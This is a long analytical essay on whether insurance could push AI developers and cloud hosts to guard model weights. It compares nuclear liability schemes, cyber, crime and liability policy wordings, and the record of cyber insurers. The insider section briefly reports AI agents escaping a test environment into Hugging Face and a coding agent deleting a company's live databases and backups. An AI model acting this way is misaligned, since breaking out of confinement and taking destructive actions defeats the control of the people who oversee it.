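Trout takes both models from American nuclear power. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, approved a draft report to Congress on how the system developed (Hanson 2021, *SECY-21-0072*). Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) prepared the final version, *The Price-Anderson Act*.

In the 1950s, the possibility of enormous claims after an accident discouraged private companies from building nuclear reactors. Insurers had only a few reactors to cover, any of which could cause a catastrophe, and no history from which to predict one. By pooling their money, they could offer $60 million of liability cover. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million from the government and capped liability at a total of $560 million. The Act was meant to ensure that the public would be compensated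 and that fear of liability would not keep companies out of the industry.

Trout cites this pool as an example of forcing insurers to offer cover. But American Nuclear Insurers, which now runs it, calls itself a voluntary association and dates its founding to 1956, the year before the Act. The government seems to have won the insurers' cooperation mainly by taking most of the risk itself. If so, the pool is not a precedent for threatening insurers without offering them anything in return.

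The nuclear system also relies on channelled liability, which directs claims to the plant's operator, regardless of who was at fault. In the American version, the operator's cover pays even if a court holds a supplier liable. Suppliers therefore don't need their own policies for the same accident, which leaves more insurance for the operator. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, all other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. AI developers have no equivalent rule. According to Noema, they are liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that taking it would have prevented the harm.

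When engineers from American Nuclear Insurers inspect a plant, they calculate an Engineering Rating Factor, which raises or lowers the plant's premium, but the financial incentive is small. The NRC puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million, for $500 million of cover. A 20% discount would save the operator about $220,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for many repairs. If the inspections make plants safer, they probably do so through the engineers' advice and the operator's need to stay insured.

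In 1975 Congress added a second layer, which the operators fund after an accident. Each must pay a share of any damage above the first layer, up to a maximum that is now about $158 million per reactor. The standard policy in the federal regulations (eCFR) comes with a bond to guarantee these payments. If an accident did $5 billion of damage, American Nuclear Insurers would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme would divide the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor.

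The second layer grew as companies built more reactors. When the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor in 1982, the two private layers passed $560 million and the government's promise to pay effectively ended for large plants. The two layers now provide more than $16 billion, including a 5% surcharge that operators can owe if claims exceed the ordinary maximum. If that money runs out, Congress has to decide whether to provide more.

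Sharing losses this way gives operators a strong reason to monitor each other but weakens their incentive to reduce their own risks. In the $5 billion example, the owner of the reactor that failed would pay less than 1% of the damage through the second layer, the same as the owner of the safest reactor in the country. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that the capped pool gives operators no incentive to consider the financial cost of dangers specific to their own plants. This is a fair criticism of the second layer, but operators still have some incentive because premiums depend partly on inspections and an operator can lose its own plant.

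The operator's insurance did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial nuclear plant, but it worked well as compensation. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and the insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

Much of the private safety system that Trout admires came afterwards. In 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of engineers, some on loan from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that the operators own, requires its members to belong to the institute and considers the institute's grades when setting premiums. The NRC now makes operators carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up their own sites after an accident, and only this mutual provides it. So an operator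 that gets a bad grade has to explain it to its competitors, who also own its insurer.

Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, found that liability and property premiums were related to measures of nuclear safety. This is some evidence that insurance influenced how operators behaved. But premiums also fall when plants become safer for other reasons, and over the same decades the NRC tightened its rules and the institute inspected the plants, so it is hard to say how much safety would have improved without the insurers.

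### Reactors and stolen weights

A nuclear accident also ruins the operator's own property. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid in claims and legal costs. Spending to prevent such an accident therefore protects both the company and its neighbours. If someone copies a developer's model weights, the developer still has them, and strangers might suffer most of the harm. The law would have to create almost all of the developer's duty to care about those strangers.

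The nuclear insurers divide their work accordingly. The mutual, with its close link to safety grades, mainly insures its members' own property, while a pool owned by outside insurers covers the public's claims. *The NTPL Insurance Market Today* describes how the mutual largely displaced the American pool in property insurance by 2010, and notes that mutuals are less important in liability insurance. However, at least one mutual, founded in Europe in 2002, was set up solely to cover nuclear operators' liability to others. Trout's proposal would follow this less common model, in which a mutual covers liability.

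Reactor operators also don't face an adversary who studies the last inspection, although Price-Anderson does cover theft and sabotage of nuclear fuel in transit. Chatham House (2019) found that several civil nuclear organisations set aside their own money against hacking and insider threats to their computer systems instead of buying insurance. Part of the nuclear industry therefore hasn't relied on insurers for the risks most similar to the theft of model weights.

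Tracing the harm is also a problem. Even when radiation spreads from a known plant, victims may struggle to prove that it caused their cancer. Someone might use a stolen model years later and in another country, perhaps after altering it. Under channelled liability, victims would know whom to sue, but they would still have to show which model the attacker used.

Channelling all liability to the developer could also weaken security at the hosts, because a host whose employee sold the weights would owe the victims nothing. The developer's insurer might have no right to recover its payout from the host, unless the hosting contract or the law preserved one. But if a model were divided among three hosts, a single insurer would have a reason to check all three, because it would pay for a theft however it happened.

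A mutual of AI developers would also have far fewer members than the nuclear scheme. With four equal members, each would in effect bear a quarter of any claim. A careless member would therefore bear a much larger share of its own loss than a reactor owner does under the second layer, so it should take more care. But a single theft could also cost each of the other three members $500 million under a $2 billion policy.

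### Competitors who own their insurer

When the nuclear operators founded their institute, most were utilities with their own territories and competed little for sales, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that many of the largest American law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete and could buy ordinary insurance. The post argues that AI companies might do the same if the law made each of them partly liable for catastrophes the others caused, and would then have a reason to monitor each other. Law firms can compare their mistakes fairly safely, but a developer that lets a competitor's engineer inspect its defences gives one more person information that could help a thief.

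The members would also have to agree on security standards and decide whom to insure, and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. American law exempts the business of insurance from much of federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption doesn't cover boycotts, and a court might not regard an agreement about how to guard models as insurance. The danger is greater when insurance is compulsory, because a mutual could keep a new developer out of the market by rejecting it or by setting a condition that only the largest developers could meet. A mandate would need to give newcomers another way to insure, perhaps through a joint underwriting association that had to accept them.

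Owners can also make their insurer too lenient. Trout rejects captives because they share their parent's optimism, but a mutual with four members could have the same problem. The members might prefer low premiums and standards they all already meet, and nobody on the board would naturally represent third parties whom a thief might harm. Trout relies partly on the required financial rating to resist pressure for low premiums, and a rating agency might well mark down an insurer that charged too little. But the rating measures the insurer's ability to pay claims, so a rich mutual could get an A even if its members guarded their weights badly.

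A mandatory insurer might also lobby for limits on liability, which would save it money. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and cites a study that found surprisingly little sign that insurers influenced the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. This is less reassuring for a mutual, because its owners would be AI developers with their own lobbyists.

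### The place of a public regulator

Nuclear insurers have always had a government regulator alongside them. The NRC licenses plants, inspects them and can order changes, so an operator that ignores its insurer still has to satisfy the NRC. Trout recognises that the threat of government action can make private regulation work better, but says he can't compare his approach in depth with licensing or direct supervision.

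Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes that federal examiners test each large developer's models and inspect its safety practices from the start. Accredited private verifiers might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. This would avoid giving developers control over their regulator, though the government would have to hire people who understand the technology.

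A country could have both a government regulator and a mutual, as the United States does for reactors. The government would set a minimum level of security for model weights, and the mutual could ask for more and charge for the remaining risk. The nuclear example gives much less support for using a mutual instead of a regulator, because the operators' institute and their mutual developed in an industry the government already licensed.

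### Bills before legislatures

No American bill seems to have proposed Trout's mandate by October 2026. The measures that the Institute for Law & AI reviewed in August rely on private verifiers, as do the federal FRONTIER Act and Connecticut's pilot. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea. The version of California's SB 813 that the institute describes offered developers a shield from liability if they met an accredited organisation's standards. That would work against regulation by insurance, which depends on liability. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, which is closer to Trout's broad mandate, but the European Commission left it out of the AI liability law it proposed in 2022.

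Even Trout's preferred mandate might not cover theft. If a thief copied a developer's weights and used the model to attack a power grid, the insurer could not exclude the damage merely because it involved critical infrastructure, but it would owe nothing unless the law made the developer liable for what the thief did. If the thief instead used the copy to win the developer's customers, no third party would have a claim against the developer, so its liability insurance would not pay for the lost sales. The mutual would have reason to prevent a theft only to the extent that it might lead to a catastrophe for which a member was liable.

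A legislature could change this by making developers liable for harm done with weights stolen from them or their hosts, and by explicitly including theft in the insurance mandate. If a model is divided among several hosts, the legislature would also have to decide whether each host needs its own policy or the developer's policy covers them all. Separate policies would give each host a reason to improve its security, since doing so could lower its own premium. A single policy would give one insurer a reason to check whether the hosts share staff or software.

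## Whether any policy would pay for stolen weights

Under a typical cyber policy, an insurer would pay to investigate a theft of model weights and might pay what a careless host owes the developer. It would not pay what the weights were worth to their owner and would probably pay for little of the harm a thief did with the copy.

Suppose a thief uses an administrator's stolen password to copy a developer's complete weights from Larkfield, the invented host from earlier sections. Investigators and lawyers cost the developer $6 million and Larkfield $4 million. The developer estimates that losing its lead over competitors will cost it $400 million, and it sues Larkfield for that sum. A year later, a gang uses the copy to attack hospitals, killing several patients and causing $800 million in damage. The developer and Larkfield each have a cyber policy with a $100 million limit. The developer's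 retention is $1 million and Larkfield's is $10 million.

The table shows how insurers would probably respond under the main kinds of policy. Large companies negotiate their own wordings, so a particular contract could differ.

| Policy | Response costs | Lost value of the weights | Developer's claim against the host | Later harm by the thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cyber | Yes | No | Not relevant | Little: no cover for injury or property damage |
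| Developer's crime | No | No | Not relevant | No |
| Developer's intellectual property | No | Usually no | Perhaps the cost of suing | No |
| Developer's general liability | No | No | Not relevant | Possibly, unless an AI or cyber exclusion applies |
| Host's cyber | Yes, for the host's own costs | Only as damages owed to the developer | Probably, up to the limit | Little |
| Host's professional liability | No | Only as damages owed to the developer | Possibly, if the host was at fault | Possibly |
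| Directors' liability | No | No | No | Only claims against the directors themselves |

### What the developer could recover itself

Response costs are the loss least open to dispute. In a sample cyber policy, Chubb (2019) agrees to pay for lawyers, forensic investigators and public relations after a security failure. The theft happened on Larkfield's machines, but the policy also covers failures on systems that a cloud company runs for the policyholder under a written contract. The developer would recover about $5 million of its $6 million in response costs. It couldn't spend the money on better defences, because Chubb won't pay to raise security above its level before the incident.

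The developer would recover none of the $400 million, however. Chubb pays to restore data after a theft, but the developer still has its weights, so it has nothing to restore. Chubb does not pay for "the economic or market value of Digital Data, including Trade Secrets", or for the research that produced the data. Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance* similarly excludes "the monetary value of profits, royalties, or lost market share related to data".

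A cyber policy that covers theft of trade secrets may not pay the owner what a stolen secret was worth. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) repeats a list from the association of American state insurance regulators, which includes theft of trade secrets among the risks that cyber policies may cover. But such coverage may pay only to investigate the theft, or to compensate a customer whose secret the policyholder lost.

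Business interruption is commonly the largest part of a cyber claim, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Cover for it wouldn't help much with stolen weights, because copying a file doesn't stop a server. If the developer shut its servers down as a precaution, it could argue that the attack had caused the interruption, but Chubb covers at most 60 days. Beazley also excludes "loss of market" from its business interruption cover.

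The result is different if the thief demands money. Chubb would reimburse a ransom that the developer paid to stop the thief from publishing confidential information, and Beazley might do the same if it had agreed to the payment in advance. So an insurer might pay $50 million for a thief's unverifiable promise to delete the copy, but nothing for the lost value if the thief kept it and made no demand.

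Insurers have reasons to avoid covering the value of the weights. A developer might calculate that it earns an extra $50 million a month because no competitor has an equally good model, and that the theft will bring competition forward by eight months, for a total loss of $400 million. But if the thief is an intelligence agency that studies the model and never sells access to it, the developer may lose no customers.

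An insurer could avoid a dispute over what stolen weights are worth by agreeing on a value in advance, as insurers do for paintings. A few specialist insurers have marketed policies on trade secrets. But models go out of date quickly, so a developer that insured a model for $400 million and then released a better one might profit from the theft of the old one. To avoid creating a severe moral hazard, the insurer would have to reduce the agreed value as the model aged.

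Crime insurance mostly covers losses of money. The crime section in Hiscox's *CyberClear Admitted Cyber Coverage Part* covers fraudulent transfers of money and securities, and Beazley's section on fraudulent bank transfers expressly excludes the theft of confidential information. Intellectual-property insurance usually pays the legal costs of defending against an infringement claim or of suing someone else. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 55 threats from AI with public information about 26 insurance products and exclusions, describes the AI extensions that Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC sell in this field as cover for defence. A developer whose weights were stolen would instead need cover for suing the thief, and even that would be of little use if nobody could identify the thief.

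### The developer's claim against the host

The weights are the developer's own secret, but to Larkfield they are a customer's secret, and insurers treat the two differently. For more than a decade, insurers have covered liability for losing other people's secrets. AIG's *Security and Privacy Coverage Section* (2013) listed third parties' trade secrets alongside personal data. Beazley covers the theft of third parties' information, including "any trade secret", and Chubb covers third parties' confidential or proprietary information.

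Any insurance money for the value of the weights would therefore most likely come from Larkfield's policy. If the developer won the full $400 million, Larkfield's insurer would owe its $100 million limit. Under Chubb's terms, the cost of Larkfield's lawyers would come out of the same $100 million.

The insurer would have grounds to contest the claim. Chubb's policy excludes intellectual property, except for liability claims over stolen confidential information. But another exception, which seems to concern only cover for the policyholder's own losses, ends by ruling out damages for "the economic or market value of Trade Secrets". An insurer facing a $400 million claim could argue that this wording also applies to liability claims. Beazley's policy excludes "future profits" from the damages it covers, and the two sides might disagree about whether that means Larkfield's profits or the developer's.

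The hosting contract also affects what insurance covers. If Larkfield had promised to pay a fixed $400 million for any theft, Chubb would cover only what Larkfield would have owed without that promise. Customers often ask a supplier to add them to its policy, but a developer that joined Larkfield's policy might lose cover for its own weights, because Beazley limits third-party information to that of someone "not insured under this Policy".

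Cloud companies more often use contracts to limit what they owe. The control from the first section costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance of theft from 5% to 1%. If Larkfield's insurer would pay $100 million after a theft, the control saves the insurer $4 million a year, so the insurer can offer a discount large enough to make Larkfield buy the control. But if the contract caps Larkfield's liability at $20 million, Larkfield loses $24 million after a theft, including its response costs, and the insurer pays $14 million of that. The control then saves the insurer $560,000 a year and Larkfield $400,000. It also saves the developer's insurer $200,000 a year by making a $5 million payment less likely. Together, the three save $1.16 million a year, which is less than the control costs.

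A developer that wants its host's insurer to care about security should therefore resist a low cap on the host's liability. The host would demand a higher fee in return, partly to pay for the extra insurance.

Larkfield may also have professional liability cover, often called technology errors and omissions, which pays when a customer suffers from poor work. Some insurers sell it as an optional part of a cyber policy, and an English town council bought a policy from Coalition (2026) without it. The customer generally has to show that the company did something wrong, according to the law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). If Larkfield had followed good practice and the thief got in anyway, the insurer might owe nothing because Larkfield wasn't liable to the customer.

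Secret sharing complicates the claim further. If Larkfield held only one of three shares and a thief copied it, Larkfield's insurer would still pay for an investigation, but the developer would have lost nothing of value. If the thief then took a second share from host B, each host could point out that its share alone had revealed nothing. A court would have to divide the $400 million between them, and each host's insurer would try to shift more of it to the other host.

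Theft can also go unnoticed for years, and the insurer that pays may not be the one that covered Larkfield at the time. Cyber liability policies usually cover claims that customers make during the policy year, even if the theft happened earlier. Suppose thieves copy the weights in 2026, and the developer discovers the theft and sues in 2029. Larkfield's 2029 insurer would normally pay, provided its policy reaches back to 2026 and Larkfield's executives hadn't known about the theft. An insurer that expects to lose the customer next year therefore has less reason to prevent a theft that nobody will notice this year.

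### Harm done with the stolen copy

Before any liability insurer pays for the attack on the hospitals, a court has to hold the developer or Larkfield liable. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) think that under American liability law a developer may be negligent if hackers get into its system and misuse it. The hospitals would gain little from suing the gang, because such people often can't pay or are beyond the reach of the courts, as Weil and colleagues point out.

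Even if the hospitals won, much of the $800 million would fall outside cyber insurance. Chubb excludes bodily injury (apart from some claims for mental distress), damage to physical property, and most losses from power cuts. Coalition's standard exclusions also include injury and tangible property. The developer's cyber insurer might pay for some of the hospitals' purely financial losses, but not for the deaths.

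Companies usually insure against injury and property damage through general liability policies, and insurers have begun to exclude AI from them. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The main one, CG 40 47, lets an insurer exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Chubb and AIG are among the insurers that can now use ISO's exclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

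Leung and colleagues note that the exclusion covers losses "arising out of" generative AI and could apply very broadly if courts read it literally. A gang that attacks a hospital with a stolen language model is using generative AI, so the developer would struggle to avoid the exclusion, though it could argue that the real cause was a burglary. Stewarts advises policyholders to resist such broad wording because an insurer could rely on it whenever AI played any part in a loss.

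W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has filed two exclusion forms that go further. One excludes AI from directors' cover and professional liability, and the other excludes the use, deployment or development of AI. The second would leave an AI developer's liability policy covering very little. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told leading insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

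Cyber insurers have mostly done the opposite. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading ones now promise to treat a security failure caused by AI like any other, and the town council's policy from Coalition includes an AI endorsement. Such a promise may come with a much lower limit, so a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim.

If news of the theft reduced the developer's share price, shareholders might sue its directors for neglecting security or misleading investors about it. According to Stewarts, directors' liability insurance may cover such claims, subject to the policy's exclusions for misconduct and AI. The insurer would then have some reason to ask the board about security, but the policy would not cover the company's own loss from the theft.

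David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny directors' cover over safety problems that staff had reported internally. This might pressure directors to fix a weakness at a host, but it might also make them less willing to have anyone write it down.

### Theft by a state

The most capable thieves work for governments, and insurers have spent years arguing about whether their policies cover attacks by governments. The best-known case began in June 2017, when the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It infected about 40,000 computers at the American drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action"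 by a government or its agents.

A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. It held that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to a cyberattack that reached Merck through commercial accounting software. The insurers still in the case settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court heard it.

The Merck case is little help to a developer whose weights a government has copied. Merck had insured its property, and NotPetya destroyed data and disabled machines. Copying the weights would damage neither the file nor the computer. Insurers are competing to cover AI data centres, which the broker Aon calls the industry's "biggest ever opportunity", but property cover on the building and its chips would not normally pay for a copied file. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has also required insurers to state whether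 property cover includes cyberattacks, so a company might no longer have a policy like Merck's.

For cyber policies, the wording matters more than the Merck ruling. Chubb's 2019 form excludes war but exempts "cyber-terrorism" from that exclusion, and defines the term broadly enough to include unauthorized access "on behalf of, or in connection with any entity or government". A developer with that policy could probably recover its response costs even if a foreign spy stole the weights.

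In an August 2022 bulletin, Lloyd's told its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies that began or renewed from the end of March 2023. The minimum exclusion covered only war, and state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Copying a company's weights from one data centre would probably not do that, unless the model was important to national defence. But insurers can exclude more than the minimum, and Stewarts reports that they widely exclude state-sponsored attacks following the 2022 bulletin and another in 2024. Coalition's policy for the town council, partly insured at Lloyd's, replaces the ordinary war exclusion with an amended one.

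Insurers would also have to show that a state was responsible, because they normally have to prove that an exclusion applies. Governments took months to blame Russia for NotPetya, which was highly visible, and they might never publicly blame anyone for a quiet theft. An exclusion could therefore save insurers less than they expect.

An exclusion for thefts by states could weaken the insurer's interest in preventing them. RAND's highest security levels are meant to withstand the most capable governments, and they require expensive measures that would be excessive against ordinary criminals. An insurer that expects not to pay for thefts by states has no reason to offer a discount for those measures, so its requirements might help a custodian reach only the lower levels.

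### Insiders and colluding hosts

A share-holder could also be the thief. If Larkfield and host B each held one share in a two-of-three scheme, their directors could agree to combine the shares and sell the model for $150 million. If Larkfield could insure itself against the developer's lawsuit, it could keep its part of the money while its insurer paid the developer's claim. Insurance is meant for losses that happen by chance, so courts generally won't enforce cover for a company's own deliberate wrongdoing, and most policies exclude it.

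Chubb excludes "any fraudulent, criminal, malicious, or intentional act" by an insured person or company. It treats whatever a company's most senior executives do in that role as the company's own acts, so Larkfield would lose its cover because of the directors' agreement. Chubb would pay Larkfield's defence costs until a final court ruling or an admission, and could then demand the money back.

If a single employee stole the share, Larkfield would still be insured against the developer's claim, because Chubb doesn't attribute an ordinary employee's crime to the company. Even a chief executive who sold the share without the company's knowledge might count as a "Rogue Actor", Chubb's term for someone whose conduct it doesn't attribute to the company. Beazley covers an unauthorized disclosure only if no one in senior management knew of, consented to or acquiesced in it. That gives Larkfield's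 executives a reason not to approve a theft, but also not to investigate a suspicious engineer too closely.

The developer's own policy could pay in either case, because the developer hadn't done anything wrong. Its insurer would pay about $5 million for the response and could then sue Larkfield and host B through subrogation. A contractual cap on liability often doesn't protect a company that has acted deliberately. But the insurer could recover only what it had paid. The developer would have to pursue the other $400 million itself, and the hosts might not be able to pay it.

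Subrogation also depends on the contracts the developer signed before the theft. An insurer that takes the developer's place gets only the rights the developer had. If the developer had promised not to sue its host, the insurer couldn't sue either, and the developer might lose its cover. Coalition requires customers to do "everything necessary to secure and preserve subrogation rights" and warns that it may reduce or reject a claim if they fail to meet their obligations.

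A single policy for the developer and all its hosts, discussed in the previous section, would weaken the threat of subrogation, because insurers generally can't use it against their own policyholders.

The insider might also be an AI agent. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stewarts thinks the victim's cyber policy could cover such an attack, since these policies usually require unauthorized access but don't require a human intruder. Coverage is less clear when the agent already has permission to use the system. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software used valid credentials to delete the company's live databases and backups. If a custodian's own agent used valid credentials to copy weights to an outside server, an insurer might argue that the access was authorized. Chubb's definition of a computer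 attack also requires a "malicious or fraudulent" act, so the developer would have to persuade a court that software could act maliciously.

### What the AI insurers sell

Specialist AI insurers might seem better placed to fill these gaps, but they mainly cover mistakes that AI systems make.

| Insurer | Main cover described publicly | Highest reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents, including false output, leaked data and copyright infringement | $50 million |
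| Armilla | Errors by AI models and failures of AI agents | $25 million |
| Munich Re | Models that perform worse than their vendor guaranteed | $50 million |
| Testudo | AI liability for mid-sized companies | Not given |

Munich Re has sold its AI cover since 2018. A vendor guarantees its model's performance to customers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. The other three are much newer. Armilla launched its liability cover in April 2025 and raised its limit in January 2026, and Testudo began selling policies that month. These insurers often test how likely a model is to make mistakes, but those tests would reveal little about who can access the weights.

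Leung and colleagues classify Armilla's and AIUC's liability products as covering "model extraction", and record no position on it for Munich Re or Testudo. This is weaker evidence of cover for stolen weights than it appears, because model extraction usually means reconstructing a model from its answers to many questions, which doesn't require access to the weights. The classifications also rely on marketing rather than contracts, and count a threat as covered if the marketing names it or uses a general phrase, such as "AI Model Error", that plausibly includes it. Leung and colleagues warn that a study of the contracts would find much less cover. They also classify ordinary cyber insurance as covering model extraction, although Chubb and Beazley both exclude the value of a stolen secret.

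None of the four insurers has published policy wording that clearly covers the value of stolen weights. One may have privately agreed to cover it, since insurers seldom publish the contracts they negotiate with large customers. Even then, a $50 million limit would cover one-eighth of the developer's $400 million loss.

Testudo's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of AI liability cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells this kind of insurance and benefits from its seeming scarce, but Anthropic has also warned investors that the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

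Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published its insurance policies. Brokers say AI companies have the usual corporate insurance, including general liability and cyber. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. That total doesn't show whether the insurers would pay anything for stolen weights, or whether they asked how OpenAI and its hosts protect the weights.

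## Whether cyber insurers have made their customers more secure

Cyber insurers have been trying for more than twenty years to reduce break-ins by thieves who adapt to each new defence. Their record is the closest thing to a test of insurers as security regulators. They have probably pushed many companies to adopt a few basic defences. It is much less clear whether insurance reduced break-ins at those companies, because the figures that insurers, brokers and regulators usually cite don't compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones.

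### Prices and questionnaires

American insurers have to file many of their policies and pricing formulas with state regulators. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) used these filings in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* to study how insurers judged and priced cyber risk. According to AFCEA, an American association for defence and communications professionals, they studied 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. Slides from an earlier talk by Romanosky and colleagues list a slightly smaller sample of 69 descriptions of coverage, 44 questionnaires and 96 rate schedules (formulas for calculating premiums).

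The questionnaires asked about the applicant's business and data, technology, written policies and legal compliance. But the answers didn't always affect the price. According to an abstract of the study quoted in Schneier's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), many insurers charged a flat rate based on the expected loss. Others adjusted the rate for the company's revenue or assets, its industry, and the limit and retention it chose. Only the more sophisticated formulas also used the answers about security.

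Suppose an insurer starts with a premium of $20,000 for a company of a certain size, multiplies it by 1.2 because the industry is risky, and multiplies it by 0.9 if the company gives good answers to the security questions. With good answers, the company pays $21,600 instead of $24,000. If it had to spend $50,000 a year on security to give those answers, the $2,400 discount won't have persuaded it to do so. An insurer with a flat rate would give it no discount.

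These filings date from before the worst of the ransomware attacks, and insurers may price differently now. They also cover a shrinking share of the market. Insurers generally don't have to file prices for surplus lines, the US term for a class of policies that cover unusual risks. Surplus lines brought in 27% of US-based insurers' cyber premiums in 2020 and 61% in 2024, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents the state regulators. Outsiders therefore know less than they did about how insurers set most prices, although Schwarcz and Wolff maintained in 2025 that revenue and industry still determined most prices.

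The questions also reflect the losses insurers first knew about. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that early cyber policies mostly covered data breaches, because state laws made companies report breaches of personal data, which gave insurers incidents to count. A model's weights file may contain no customer records, so an insurer using a form designed around personal data could rate the file's custodian as a small risk.

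### The ransomware surge

Insurers tried hardest to change their customers' security after a surge in ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers did not expect the rise in claims in 2019 and 2020, and responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

The table shows premiums and policies for insurers based in the United States. The loss ratio is the share of premiums spent on claims, including defense costs.

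| Year | Premiums | Change in premiums | Policies | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.26 billion | +11.5% | 3.3 million | 44.6% |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | +21.7% | 4.0 million | 66.9% |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | +75.3% | 3.7 million | 66.4% |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | +50.5% | 3.9 million | 40–50% (average for 2022–2024) |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | −0.2% | 4.4 million | 40–50% (average for 2022–2024) |
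| 2024 | $7.08 billion | −2.3% | 4.4 million | 48.7% |
| 2025 | $7.46 billion | +5.3% | 5.8 million | 53% |

The loss ratios up to 2021 are averages for the twenty largest insurance groups, from NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2022). The range for 2022 to 2024 comes from the American Academy of Actuaries. The last two ratios cover the whole industry and come from Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026).

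In 2021 total premiums rose by three-quarters while the number of policies fell, so the average premium rose by about 88%. The loss ratio hardly changed that year, partly because insurers earn a premium gradually over the life of the policy. They sold policies worth $4.8 billion in premiums in 2021 but had earned only $3.6 billion by the end of the year.

Insurers also offered less cover, often reducing limits to between $1 million and $3 million and setting lower limits for ransomware within the policy. They examined applicants' defences and supplier risks more closely, and many refused to cover companies without multi-factor authentication.

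Two years later, NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) credited the higher prices and tighter terms with "improved cybersecurity hygiene". The loss ratio did fall after 2021, but higher prices would have reduced it even if nobody's security had improved. ProgramBusiness' *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022* cites figures from the broker Aon showing that the average premium for a standalone cyber policy rose by 45% in 2022 and the frequency of claims fell by 12%. Starting from a loss ratio of 66%, the price rise alone would reduce it to about 46%. The fall in claims would then reduce it to about 40%, if the average claim cost the same as before. On this rough calculation, higher prices account for about three-quarters of the fall in the loss ratio.

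Higher retentions may explain part of the 12% fall, since companies have less reason to report small incidents that their insurer wouldn't pay for. Criminals may also have attacked less that year.

Loss ratios are poor evidence about security because they measure insurers' results. If an insurer's customers halved their losses and the insurer halved its premiums to match, the ratio would stay the same. The ratios also differ widely between companies, ranging from 24.6% to 114.1% among the twenty largest groups in 2020 (NAIC, 2021). The Hartford had a ratio of 16% in 2021 and between 11% and 12% in both 2023 and 2024. We can't tell from these ratios whether it chose safer customers, made its customers safer, charged them more or covered less.

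### Whether demands eased when prices fell

Prices fell once insurers were profitable again. According to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), the rating agency AM Best counted eight consecutive quarters of US price cuts up to the first quarter of 2026. The broker Marsh, whose figures NAIC used in 2025, dated the first fall to the end of 2024, about six months later than AM Best's count implies. The small rise in premiums in 2025 was mostly an accounting effect of the insurer Beazley moving business from an offshore company to an American one.

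Insurers are now cutting prices even though claims are costing them more. An AM Best analyst quoted by Reinsurance News contrasts this with the ransomware surge, when prices rose immediately. If sceptics are right that competition weakens insurers as regulators, insurers should have dropped their security demands during these years.

Cyber insurers don't seem to have made their customers more secure, although they now demand more of them. Rosanes's *Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions* reported in September 2026 that underwriters wanted documented evidence that customers were improving their controls, where a questionnaire had once been enough. TechTarget's *What CIOs need to know about cyber risk insurance issues* describes the same change. National Law Review's *The Tightening Gate*, an alert for law firm clients, says that most insurers now require some combination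 of multi-factor authentication, software that watches each machine for intruders, and protected backups. Insurers increasingly regard codes sent by text message as inadequate, and a company can lose its cover because a single control is missing.

These accounts come largely from people who advise companies on insurance or sell them security products, and who benefit if customers think insurers are strict. But the accounts agree with each other, and the change they describe is the opposite of what competition would predict.

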